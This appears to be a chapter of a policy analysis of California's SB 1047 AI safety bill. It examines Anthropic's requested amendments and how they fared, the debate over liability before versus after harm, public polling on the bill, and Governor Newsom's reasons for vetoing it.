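On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would if the committee made all the changes Anthropic proposed. If the committee made only some, the company "may or may not" support the result. Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that large developers should have a safety plan, tell the public honestly how it works, and have a reason to make it effective. It blamed much of the opposition on provisions that had little to do with that core.

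The letter contains 17 distinct requests, counting each two-part request as two. The table compares them with the bill text the California Legislature sent to Newsom.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome | What the final text did |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted | Limited penalties in this way, more or less, but allowed court orders for any violation |
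| Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted | Made it the first of four factors |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted | Abolished it |
| Let the Government Operations Agency raise the coverage threshold | Partly adopted | Let the agency move the computing threshold up or down, and gave it other powers |
| Drop the price rules | Adopted | Dropped them |
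| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Refused | Kept them |
| Protect whistleblowers only on false statements and breaches of the company's plan | Refused | Kept the wider protection |
| Ask for less exact and repeatable test procedures | Partly adopted | Moved the detailed record from before training to before release |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has finished assessing it | Adopted | Exempted reasonable evaluation |
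| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Adopted | Removed them |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from critical harms | Partly adopted | Lifted duties that strictly conflicted with a federal contract |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused | Kept "other grave harms" |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the Division | Adopted | Required publication, with a copy for the Attorney General |
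| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly adopted | Spared them from running their own complaint channels |
| Count fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted | Adopted the $10 million minimum |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Partly adopted | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy |
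| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused | Kept 72 hours |

On this reading, the legislature adopted six requests, partly adopted seven and refused four. Anthropic called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The requests were not equally important, since abolishing a state office mattered more than clarifying when outsiders could test a model.

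Anthropic's fine-tuning request succeeded only in part, though it looks like a complete success. Its proposed threshold would always have been 10 percent of the original model's cost, because every covered model would have cost more than $100 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, a company could have spent nearly $100 million on fine-tuning before it took on a developer's duties. The final text instead set the minimum at $10 million, together with a separate limit on computing.

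Anthropic had a financial interest in many of its requests, since it would have had to comply with the rules it wanted to remove. It also had an interest in keeping the other rules. The company had published its own safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, before most of its competitors had one, so a law that made such plans compulsory would have been a relatively small burden. The letter's central argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

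### Liability before or after a catastrophe

Under the July text, California could have penalised a developer for an inadequate safety plan even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" in its letter and proposed relying mainly on deterrence instead. Each large developer would publish a plan, but the state would not decide what was in it. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had misused the model.

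In its letter, Anthropic explained this last point by comparing AI with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, it argued, a court shouldn't blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help, so it should have to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. Anthropic was therefore asking for less enforcement before a disaster while accepting a responsibility that many other opponents had denounced.

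Anthropic's main argument for waiting was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first in the industry and less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months writing it, yet they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. An agency with no experience of building such models might order the wrong tests, and companies would spend money on those instead of better ones. If developers knew they would pay for a disaster, they could use their own knowledge to prevent one and change their methods as they learned. Anthropic added that this approach should suit honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril".

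The obvious problem is that other people would be in danger too. Deterrence works well if a company can pay for all the damage it might do, but much less well if the damage exceeds everything it owns.

The threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters, which were the bill's main concern, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is worth $20 billion and that $100 million of precautions would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The precautions would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, ten times what they cost. But they would save the company's owners only $20 million in expected losses, so the owners have no financial reason to pay for them. If the disaster would instead cost $10 billion, the company could pay for it in full, and its interests would match everyone else's.

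Money also can't undo mass deaths. A lawsuit may compensate the survivors and frighten other developers into being more careful, but only after the first catastrophe. Insurance, which Anthropic's second letter mentioned as one way to create incentives, could help a little. A law might require developers to insure against disasters larger than they could pay for, which would give insurers a reason to inspect their precautions, but no insurer could cover an unlimited loss.

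Anthropic's proposal would have left the state with some power to act early. The Attorney General could still have sued a company that had no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it, or that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. But if a company followed a weak plan, the state could not have sued until catastrophe was imminent. The state would also have been less likely to notice the danger in time, because Anthropic wanted to protect fewer whistleblowers and give companies 15 days to report incidents.

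In a later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio. Precautions based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence could make protection impossible if AI's abilities suddenly jump. Anthropic's letter is persuasive about the first danger as a reason not to let officials prescribe particular tests in 2024, but less persuasive as a reason not to let a court stop a reckless release. The final bill came fairly close to making this distinction, since its official guidance wasn't binding on developers but its court orders would have been.

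### What the concessions bought

After Wiener adopted about half of the changes Anthropic had proposed, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the new bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it added, "we are not certain of this". The company thought it could comply without much trouble, and it valued the requirement that developers be honest about their safety plans, because some companies still had no plan and others were vague about theirs. It remained worried that courts could issue orders before any harm occurred and that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It asked the state to use its powers sparingly.

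He got less from everyone else. Anthropic had hoped in July that its changes would win over a wider range of people, but OpenAI announced its opposition on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. Google had been willing to drop its opposition if legislators changed the bill, but the August changes were evidently not enough. The week before the amendments, Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Meta declined to discuss the new version. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the investors who had led the public campaign, also stayed opposed.

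Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance". He thought they would appease a couple of leading companies without helping universities or open-source developers. This was too harsh, since the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning helped people who adapted open models. But he was right that the amendments reduced without solving the largest remaining problem for open-source developers, their possible liability for what strangers did with a published model.

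Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote on August 15, the day Wiener announced the amendments, so they had probably decided before they could study the new text.

The amendments may still have won some support from legislators. The Appropriations Committee could have let the bill die on the suspense file without explaining why, but it released the bill. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the newspaper that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. Wicks said after the meeting that many legislators wanted guardrails that didn't stifle innovation. We can't know how the July version would have fared, but a bill that had kept its perjury clause and its new state agency would have been harder for an undecided member to defend.

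### Payment or improvement

When bargaining over a bill, a union can offer a legislator volunteers, and a large company can offer donations or a new office in the district. The sponsors of SB 1047 had a few staff, some respected scientists and no large bloc of voters. Wiener could trade favours with colleagues, but he had little to offer developers and investors except changes to the bill itself.

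Making concessions before opponents agree to support a bill is a poor way to win them over, because they can accept the concessions and keep fighting. Once Wiener had given up penalties before harm occurred, Meta benefited whether it supported the bill or not. He could have withheld the amendments until companies promised their support, but the session was about to end and he needed the committee's approval first. The concessions also hurt residents who each had too little at stake to read the amendments, let alone complain about them.

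Wiener presented the changes as a balance. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes him as saying that they "do not reflect 100% of the changes requested by all stakeholders" but dealt with industry's core concerns. One could go further and argue that the amendments improved the bill, regardless of who requested them.

There are good reasons for that view. Price rules do nothing to prevent a biological attack. The perjury clause frightened people and would probably have led to few prosecutions, if any. Developers can't describe every test in advance for a model that takes months to train. Reasonable care is easier for a court to apply than reasonable assurance, and a published safety plan is more useful to outsiders than one in a government file. The legislature also did things it would not have done merely to placate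 opponents. It refused requests that mattered to Anthropic, such as the longer deadline for reporting incidents, and brought audits forward by two years, which few developers would have wanted.

Anthropic also thought SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters "underrated" the burden of rules that did little for safety "until very late in the process". If so, some of the provisions the sponsors gave up in August were never worth including, and leaving them out in February might have reduced the opposition.

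Two of the August changes are harder to describe as improvements. They removed an office with its own technical staff and a penalty that didn't depend on harm. The office might have noticed a weak safety plan that the Attorney General's lawyers would miss, and the penalty would have given companies a reason to fix such a plan early. Anthropic had serious objections to both provisions, so a supporter of the bill could have accepted their removal on principle. But with more votes, the sponsors could at least have chosen to keep the office and limit what it could demand.

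## What polls showed about public support

In 2024 polls, support for SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 78 percent, mostly depending on how pollsters described the bill. Californians who read a short description with arguments from both sides favoured it by more than two to one. But few of them probably had a firm opinion before the poll, and politicians have little to fear from a majority that isn't thinking about the issue when it votes.

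Groups that wanted regulation ran most of the polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The organisation behind another sponsor hired YouGov for a national poll, Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran three polls of its own, including its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July and the survey behind its *Poll* in early August. It then agreed the wording of a fourth with a critic of the bill and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

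The only poll showing more opposition than support was *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, by the pollster Adam Rosenblatt (2024). The survey did not name a client, but the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that it was the California Chamber of Commerce's poll.

| Pollster and sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | What respondents read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
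| David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | The supporters' case | 77% for |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians | AIPI's description, with arguments from both sides | 59% for, 20% against |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | AIPI's description, with arguments from both sides | 65% for, 25% against |
| Rosenblatt for the California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | The opponents' case | 28% for, 46% against |
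| AIPI, as reported by The American Prospect | Late August | California voters | AIPI's description, with arguments from both sides | 70% for |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | The supporters' case | 78% for, 12% against |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | A jointly worded description, with arguments from both sides | 62% for, 25% against |

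### How the wording moved the answers

Before answering the question about SB 1047, the Chamber's respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The state had about 18 million jobs at the time. They then read that "small startup companies" might face "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The description didn't mention safety tests, cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it didn't explain the bill's purpose.

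A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. The bill did allow fines of that size, but hardly any start-up would have trained a model expensive enough to be covered, and developers did not have to obey the state's guidance.

Wiener called the survey a push poll, which usually means a fake survey used to spread a message to many thousands of people. This one had about a thousand respondents and reported their answers, so it makes more sense as a test of the opponents' message. If voters had heard only the opponents' case, more would probably have opposed the bill than supported it, though opposition among the respondents fell short of a majority.

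David Binder and YouGov asked almost the same question, so it is not surprising that they found similar support, 77 and 78 percent. Their respondents read that companies would have to test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could "cause catastrophic harm to society". Hardly anyone opposes reasonable safeguards against a catastrophe, and respondents read nothing about costs, open-weight models or any other objection.

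AIPI's July question included objections to the bill, such as red tape and harm to small developers. But it described the bill as making companies liable if their models caused a catastrophe and they "did not take appropriate precautions", so opposing the bill seemed like siding with a careless company. The question also portrayed opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents less sympathetic.

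The choice of answers mattered too. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80 percent wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but the only answers listed for that question were "sign it" and "reject it". The other 20 percent chose "reject it", although when the same people were asked earlier whether they supported the bill, only 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent weren't sure. AIPI's July poll let respondents say they weren't sure what Newsom should do, and 34 percent did, while 52 percent wanted him to sign and 14 percent wanted a veto. AIPI polled Californians, and did so before the bill passed, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the extra option probably explains much of the difference.

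YouGov then told its respondents about the public computing centre, CalCompute, and asked again. The share who wanted Newsom to sign fell from 80 to 72 percent overall and from 71 to 59 percent among Republicans. CalCompute had helped the bill gain a sponsor, but on this evidence it made the bill less popular with voters.

Pollsters also got very different answers about whether states should regulate AI. Rosenblatt reported that likely voters preferred federal to state action by 51 to 25 percent. His question did not offer "both" as an answer or mention that Congress had passed nothing. In the jointly worded poll a month later, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. A later national survey, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, found that 73 percent wanted both the states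 and the federal government to regulate AI.

### The jointly worded poll

The jointly worded poll gives the best single estimate of support, because Dean Ball, who had been writing against the bill for months, had a say in the questions. He and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, described to respondents the bill's safety protocols, audits and new state board, and the lawsuits it would allow the Attorney General to bring. Respondents also read opponents' argument that the bill could centralise power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, and supporters' argument that powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

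On this wording, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Majorities of Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) supported it.

The question was not perfectly neutral. It gave the bill's full name, which begins "Safe and Secure", and presented the supporters' argument last. But respondents did not learn that the bill exempted models costing less than $100 million, which might have reassured people worried about small companies. The wording is very unlikely to have produced a lead of 37 points.

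The result also suggests that AIPI's own wording was less slanted than critics thought. Among people who took a side, 75 percent supported the bill in AIPI's July poll, 72 percent in early August and 71 percent in the jointly worded poll.

An opinion article in The Guardian claimed that six statewide polls with arguments from both sides had shown strong majorities for the bill, and that support had risen over time. The published question in at least one statewide poll, David Binder's, included no opposing arguments. Support in AIPI's polls did rise from 59 to 65 percent between July and early August, but opposition also rose, from 20 to 25 percent, as fewer people were unsure. The changes seem to have come more from undecided people forming opinions than from people switching sides.

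Some of the support was soft. Later in the joint poll, respondents saw lists of prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large union, and prominent opponents, including Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and many AI start-ups and investors. Only 48 percent then sided with the supporters, against 33 percent for the opponents. Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to side with the supporters, at 50 percent to 47 percent. Choosing between two camps isn't quite the same as judging the bill, but Pelosi's name may well have made some Democrats hesitate.

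People also liked the bill's aims more than the institutions it would create. In July, AIPI found 74 percent in favour of requiring safety measures for advanced models and 5 percent against. A smaller majority, 53 percent, supported the proposed Frontier Model Division, and 34 percent were unsure. When the Chamber wrote about bureaucrats, it was therefore targeting a less popular part of the bill.

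Support for the bill was broad. Economic Security Project Action cited a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75 percent of the state's Latino voters backed it. In AIPI's *New Poll*, a summary of the July survey, respondents in the tech industry supported it by 64 to 17 percent. They were a small part of the sample, and most people in that industry don't work for an AI developer, but the figures show no sign of widespread opposition among tech workers.

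### How much voters knew and cared

These majorities don't show how many Californians had heard of SB 1047. The closest measure is from the Chamber's poll, in which 87 percent of likely voters said they had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but that question was about the technology, not the bill.

Indirect evidence suggests that most people knew very little about the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 38 percent were unsure how their legislators should vote, even though they had just read a description of the bill and the arguments on both sides. Support was 28 percent in an August poll that used a hostile description and 62 percent in a September poll that used a balanced one. Sampling error can't explain that gap, since both polls had margins of less than four points. The descriptions could hardly have made such a difference if most voters had already known what the bill did.

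The polls mainly measured how people reacted to a description of the bill. Those reactions indicate what the public might think if the issue became prominent, but they don't show that voters were already demanding the bill.

These polls also make it hard to judge how much AI mattered to voters relative to other issues. David Binder Research reported that 86 percent of likely voters called AI safety rules an important priority for California, and 61 percent a very important one. But respondents did not have to choose between AI and other issues, such as the cost of housing, and it is easy to call one more thing important. AIPI had good reason to emphasize public concern, since its stated mission includes pressing lawmakers to act, so its acknowledgment in press releases that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics" is more informative than the 86 percent figure.

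AIPI also asked in July how people would react if their state representative supported the bill. Forty-seven percent said it would make no difference, 38 percent said they would be more likely to vote for the representative, and 16 percent said they would be more likely to vote against. These answers suggest a large electoral benefit from supporting the bill, but they probably overstate it, because respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about the bill and few will do so again before an election.

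Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed out that voters had said they would hold the governor responsible for a future AI catastrophe if he vetoed the bill. A governor might reasonably worry about that, but the catastrophe would have to happen first, and voters would have to remember a bill that most of them probably hadn't followed. Their answer doesn't show that Newsom would lose votes over the veto if nothing went wrong.

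### Why a majority had little bargaining power

A politician gains from a popular position only if people base their votes on it, which is why Culpepper expects business to do well on issues that few voters follow. The table applies invented rates of vote-switching to the 62 and 25 percent from the jointly worded poll.

| People who would change their vote over the bill | Votes gained by supporting it | Votes lost | Net effect |
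|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of supporters and 1% of opponents | 0.62% | 0.25% | +0.37 points |
| 1% of supporters and 5% of opponents | 0.62% | 1.25% | −0.63 points |
| 20% of supporters and 20% of opponents | 12.4% | 5% | +7.4 points |

In the first case, a 37-point lead in the polls is worth about a third of a point in the election. In the second, the less popular position wins more votes because the opponents include people who think the law threatens their jobs or companies. Supporting the bill gains a politician a significant number of votes only in the third case, when many people on both sides care enough to change their vote. These figures exclude the donations and endorsements a politician might lose.

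Public support was also hard to use in bargaining, because nobody could promise or withhold the votes of the 62 percent. The bill's sponsors could show Newsom a poll, but they could not make the respondents act on their answers.

In early August 2024, the month SB 1047 was amended, AIPI asked Californians about the changes Anthropic wanted. Respondents preferred to keep the Frontier Model Division (56 to 16 percent) and opposed letting companies black out parts of their published safety plans (51 to 25 percent). They also wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred and favoured broad protection for whistleblowers (both 69 to 17 percent).

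Ten days after the poll ended, Wiener announced amendments that abolished the Division, limited the penalties companies could face before any harm occurred, and let companies redact their plans. Of the four measures that majorities had supported, only the whistleblower protections survived in full.

These answers shouldn't carry too much weight. AIPI described Anthropic as wanting to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, although Anthropic's letter would have let the state act earlier in some cases. Most respondents had also probably never thought about redactions. That is also why Wiener could go against their views with little political risk, while Anthropic had read the bill closely and could offer its support in return for changes.

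### Polls after the veto

Later polls showed that AI regulation remained popular, but they are weaker evidence that it influenced how people voted. In 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, Common Sense Media found that 59 percent of voters opposed the ban. Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent. Among all voters, 52 percent said the ban made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15 percent said it made them more likely to. This comes closer to measuring salience, because people were weighing AI as one part of a much larger package. But the pollster had drawn their attention to that part, and the fact that people disliked a budget bill does not mean they would change their vote over it.

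The same caution applies to a May 2026 survey in the Southern California district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman. Public Policy Polling conducted it for an advocacy group that opposed his plans for AI legislation. According to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), 56 percent of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic AI risk. Many of them may still prefer him to a Democrat for other reasons.

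GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported that Massachusetts voters generally supported nine safety measures, including yearly updates to safety plans, protection for employees who report dangers and penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Nearly 40 percent of respondents used AI tools several times a week. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a group that works on AI safety policy, thought people felt "a little powerless" and wanted to use what influence they had through their elected representatives.

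AI may matter more to voters as it becomes part of their daily lives, though not necessarily because of the dangers that SB 1047 addressed. The Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported majorities against weaker chatbot rules and against more data centres, which the group blamed for higher home energy costs. A family that sees its electricity bill go up every month may care more about stopping the next data centre than about the contents of a developer's safety plan.

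## Why the governor vetoed the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that he was vetoing SB 1047 because it regulated AI models based on their size and not on how dangerous they were. Many of the bill's supporters thought this was an excuse. He probably believed the bill would be bad for California, but his other remarks suggest he worried more about the state's AI industry than about the small models the bill left out. Several of his donors and friends had reasons to share that worry, but there is no public record of how much they influenced him.

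### One person instead of 120

The bill's opponents lost in the 120-seat legislature by margins that would have been hard to close. To leave the bill one vote short of a majority, they would have had to turn eight of the 48 members who voted for it in the Assembly, or ten of the 30 who voted for it in the Senate's final vote. Once both houses had passed the bill, they had to persuade only Newsom to veto it.

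This made personal access more valuable. A trade association can send lobbyists to dozens of legislators' offices, but an investor who knows the governor may achieve more with one phone call. Newsom came close to admitting this days before the veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* quotes him saying that with SB 1047, "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He also described standing backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued about whether he should sign.

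He may have been exaggerating, but a governor who had already decided wouldn't usually talk like that. If he was still undecided in September, the people who reached him in those weeks could have changed the result. Supporters had the same opportunity, and scientists, actors and AI company employees all wrote to him. The public had less leverage because Newsom was in his second and final term, so even Californians who cared strongly about the bill could not vote him out over it.

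### The campaign for a veto

On August 15, the day a committee released the bill to the full Assembly, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto it. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described this as an unusual step into state politics.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, they argued that methods for measuring and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They thought the bill focused on extreme scenarios, neglected existing problems like misinformation and deepfakes, and endangered the state's economy for very little gain in safety.

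Lofgren had already written to Wiener on August 7. According to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, one of her complaints was that companies would have to comply with guidelines nobody had yet developed. By then the bill only required developers to consider official guidance, so the complaint was out of date.

Her next letter was more careful. On August 19 Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, and sent Newsom a copy. They acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill and said they would support its whistleblower protections, its public reporting rules and CalCompute. But they still thought there was too little evidence for such a restrictive law. To prevent biological or chemical attacks, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools an attacker would need. They also thought states should defer to Congress on AI. Rivas was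 evidently not persuaded, because the California Legislature's record of the vote lists him among the 48 ayes.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also came out against the bill in mid-August. In her statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, she wrote that many members of Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and pointed readers to the letters from Lofgren and the other members. She also called the bill "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

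Politico suggested that Pelosi had a family reason to oppose Wiener, who might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied this in an interview with KQED, saying that the bill "has nothing to do with elections". The possible rivalry explains little of the opposition, since seven other House Democrats had signed Lofgren's letter without any such family reason.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied on behalf of Encode Justice to Pelosi and the eight signatories. He found it surprising that members of Congress would try to stop a state from making AI rules when Congress couldn't agree on its own.

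San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, had also come out against the bill by the end of August. Like the members from Silicon Valley, she represented many people who worked for technology companies, so her position was not surprising. Whether she also pressed Newsom in private is not publicly known.

Trade groups sent the governor more formal requests. On August 28, the day of the Assembly vote, at least eight organisations asked him to veto the bill, including the Bay Area Council and TechFreedom, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Two days later, in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), technology associations told him the bill would undermine innovation, hurt the state's economy and weaken national security. A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, said the bill's basic mistake was that it "regulates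 model development instead of misuse".

Much less is known about private lobbying. Transformer, which supported the bill, wrote that the investor Ron Conway had reportedly lobbied hard against it and had seemingly threatened Wiener's career. Conway was close to Pelosi and Newsom and owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. The Los Angeles Times lists him among the technology executives and investors who each gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's anti-recall campaign. The account of the threat is second-hand, and neither article describes a conversation between Conway and the governor.

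Transformer also reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom's. The hire is good evidence that the firm wanted access to Newsom, and weaker evidence that the access changed his mind. After the veto, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism", but he would presumably have done so whatever Newsom's reasons were.

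### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, then made four connected arguments against the bill.

The governor first objected to the bill's use of model size to measure risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. This concern is reasonable, because a model trained mainly on biological data might help someone design a virus and cost far less than $100 million. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a process called distillation, so an ability that first appears in an expensive model may later appear in a cheap one.

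The obvious way to close the gap Newsom complained about was to cover more models. The bill had done so until June, when the Assembly added the $100 million minimum to answer the opposite complaint, from people who feared the bill would hurt start-ups. If Newsom had wanted the gap closed, his staff could have told Wiener during the summer.

Newsom's second argument was that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". Any law that deals with part of a problem could have this effect, including the AI laws he signed the same month. The public would also have to know about the law and overestimate it, and the polls suggest most Californians knew very little about SB 1047. The argument is more plausible for legislators, who might have passed one AI safety law and moved on to other issues.

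Newsom's third objection was that the bill ignored how people use a model. Its rules did not depend on whether a system was working in a high-risk setting, making important decisions or handling sensitive data, and it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. For example, the bill would have covered a large model that answered customers' questions but exempted a small one that helped run an electrical grid.

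That description is broadly accurate, although the burden would have fallen on the company that trained the large model, not on the shop that used it to answer questions. But the bill ignored use because the same general-purpose model can answer a question about a refund and a question about a virus, and its developer can't know in advance which one people will ask. Once the developer has published the model's parameters, it can't control the answer either. The blog thezvi, which supported the bill, argued that rules about use would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, since a terrorist would ignore them. It also expected such rules to burden far more businesses than SB 1047 would have. Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, shared this fear.

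Rules about how AI is used make more sense for the harms Newsom listed elsewhere in his message, such as deepfakes and threats to privacy. He and Wiener partly disagreed about which dangers mattered most.

Finally, Newsom wanted more evidence. He wrote that California should not settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant a study of what AI could do and how fast it was improving. He also agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. These positions are compatible, because researchers can measure a model's abilities before anyone misuses them. But SB 1047's testing and reporting rules would have produced some of the evidence he wanted.

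Newsom left out several of the opponents' favourite arguments. He did not mention open-weight models or companies leaving California, or claim that the bill made developers liable for other people's crimes. He also rejected the view of OpenAI, Lofgren and Pelosi that AI safety was a matter for the federal government, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

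The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) compiles Newsom's veto messages on Senate bills. He often cited the state budget, which had just faced a $44.9 billion shortfall, but he did not mention cost in his message on SB 1047. When he vetoed SB 1022, a civil rights bill, on the same day, he identified the one deadline he considered too long and invited the legislature to send back the rest of the bill with a shorter one. He requested no particular change to SB 1047. Either he objected to the whole approach or he had not yet decided what he wanted in its place.

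### The case that he meant it

Some of the scepticism about Newsom's reasons goes too far. The blogger thezvi thought it was nonsense that Newsom had vetoed the bill because it covered too little, and several people he quotes agreed. They pointed out that Newsom had warned earlier in September of a "chilling effect" on smaller developers, and was now objecting that the bill did not cover them. Pelosi seems to have missed the change, since she thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate" just after he had complained that the bill left out small models.

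These statements are consistent for someone who thinks that danger depends on how people use AI. Such a person could object both to exempting a small model in a hospital and to restricting a large one in a call centre, and might also think that a bill aimed at large models would discourage people who build on them. Lofgren and Eshoo had already raised the complaint about size before the veto, writing in August that legislators should find ways for small firms to comply safely with the same requirements as large ones.

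His other decisions that autumn partly fit this view. He signed 17 AI bills in 2024, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call, and many of them dealt with particular uses. One required health care providers to tell patients when AI had written certain messages to them, and another restricted contracts that let a company use a digital copy of a performer. But he vetoed SB 892, which also dealt with use and would have set standards for the automated decision systems that the state buys. He rejected it because of its cost and the disruption it would cause to work already under way.

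Newsom also acted on his call for evidence. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that, on the day of the veto, he announced that experts, including the bill's critic Fei-Fei Li, would help the state work out suitable protections. He also told state agencies to expand their assessments of catastrophic risks. He would have had little reason to do this if he only wanted the subject to go away, although setting up a study is also a common way to soften a refusal.

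Newsom's argument about size is less convincing in light of SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, which he signed in 2025. It again applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how people used the models. If the size threshold had been his main objection to SB 1047, he should have objected to SB 53 too. He may have changed his mind, but more likely he could accept a size threshold when the duties attached to it were lighter.

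The evidence that Newsom sincerely disliked SB 1047 is fairly good, but the evidence that he disliked it mainly for the reasons in his veto message is weak. People with no obvious stake in pleasing him disliked the bill too. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, said it wanted AI regulation but feared this bill would shut out people working with open models.

### Friends and donors

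Newsom has been close to technology executives for most of his career. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were guests at his wedding in 2008, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. Besides Conway, the people who gave more than $100,000 each to fight the recall included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

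These connections might have influenced him in two ways. Donors could have asked for a veto, openly or by implication. Or he could have absorbed their worldview over twenty years of friendship, without anyone asking for a veto. The second kind of influence is very hard to distinguish from sincere belief, because it works by producing sincere belief. The recall campaign took place in 2021, before SB 1047 or ChatGPT existed, so the donors can't have had this bill in mind.

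Newsom has also acted against the industry's wishes. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections of NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta and Google. After he signed a children's online privacy law in 2022, NetChoice sued to block it, and he complained directly to technology executives. He signed bills against election deepfakes on stage with Benioff at a Salesforce conference, less than two weeks before he vetoed SB 1047.

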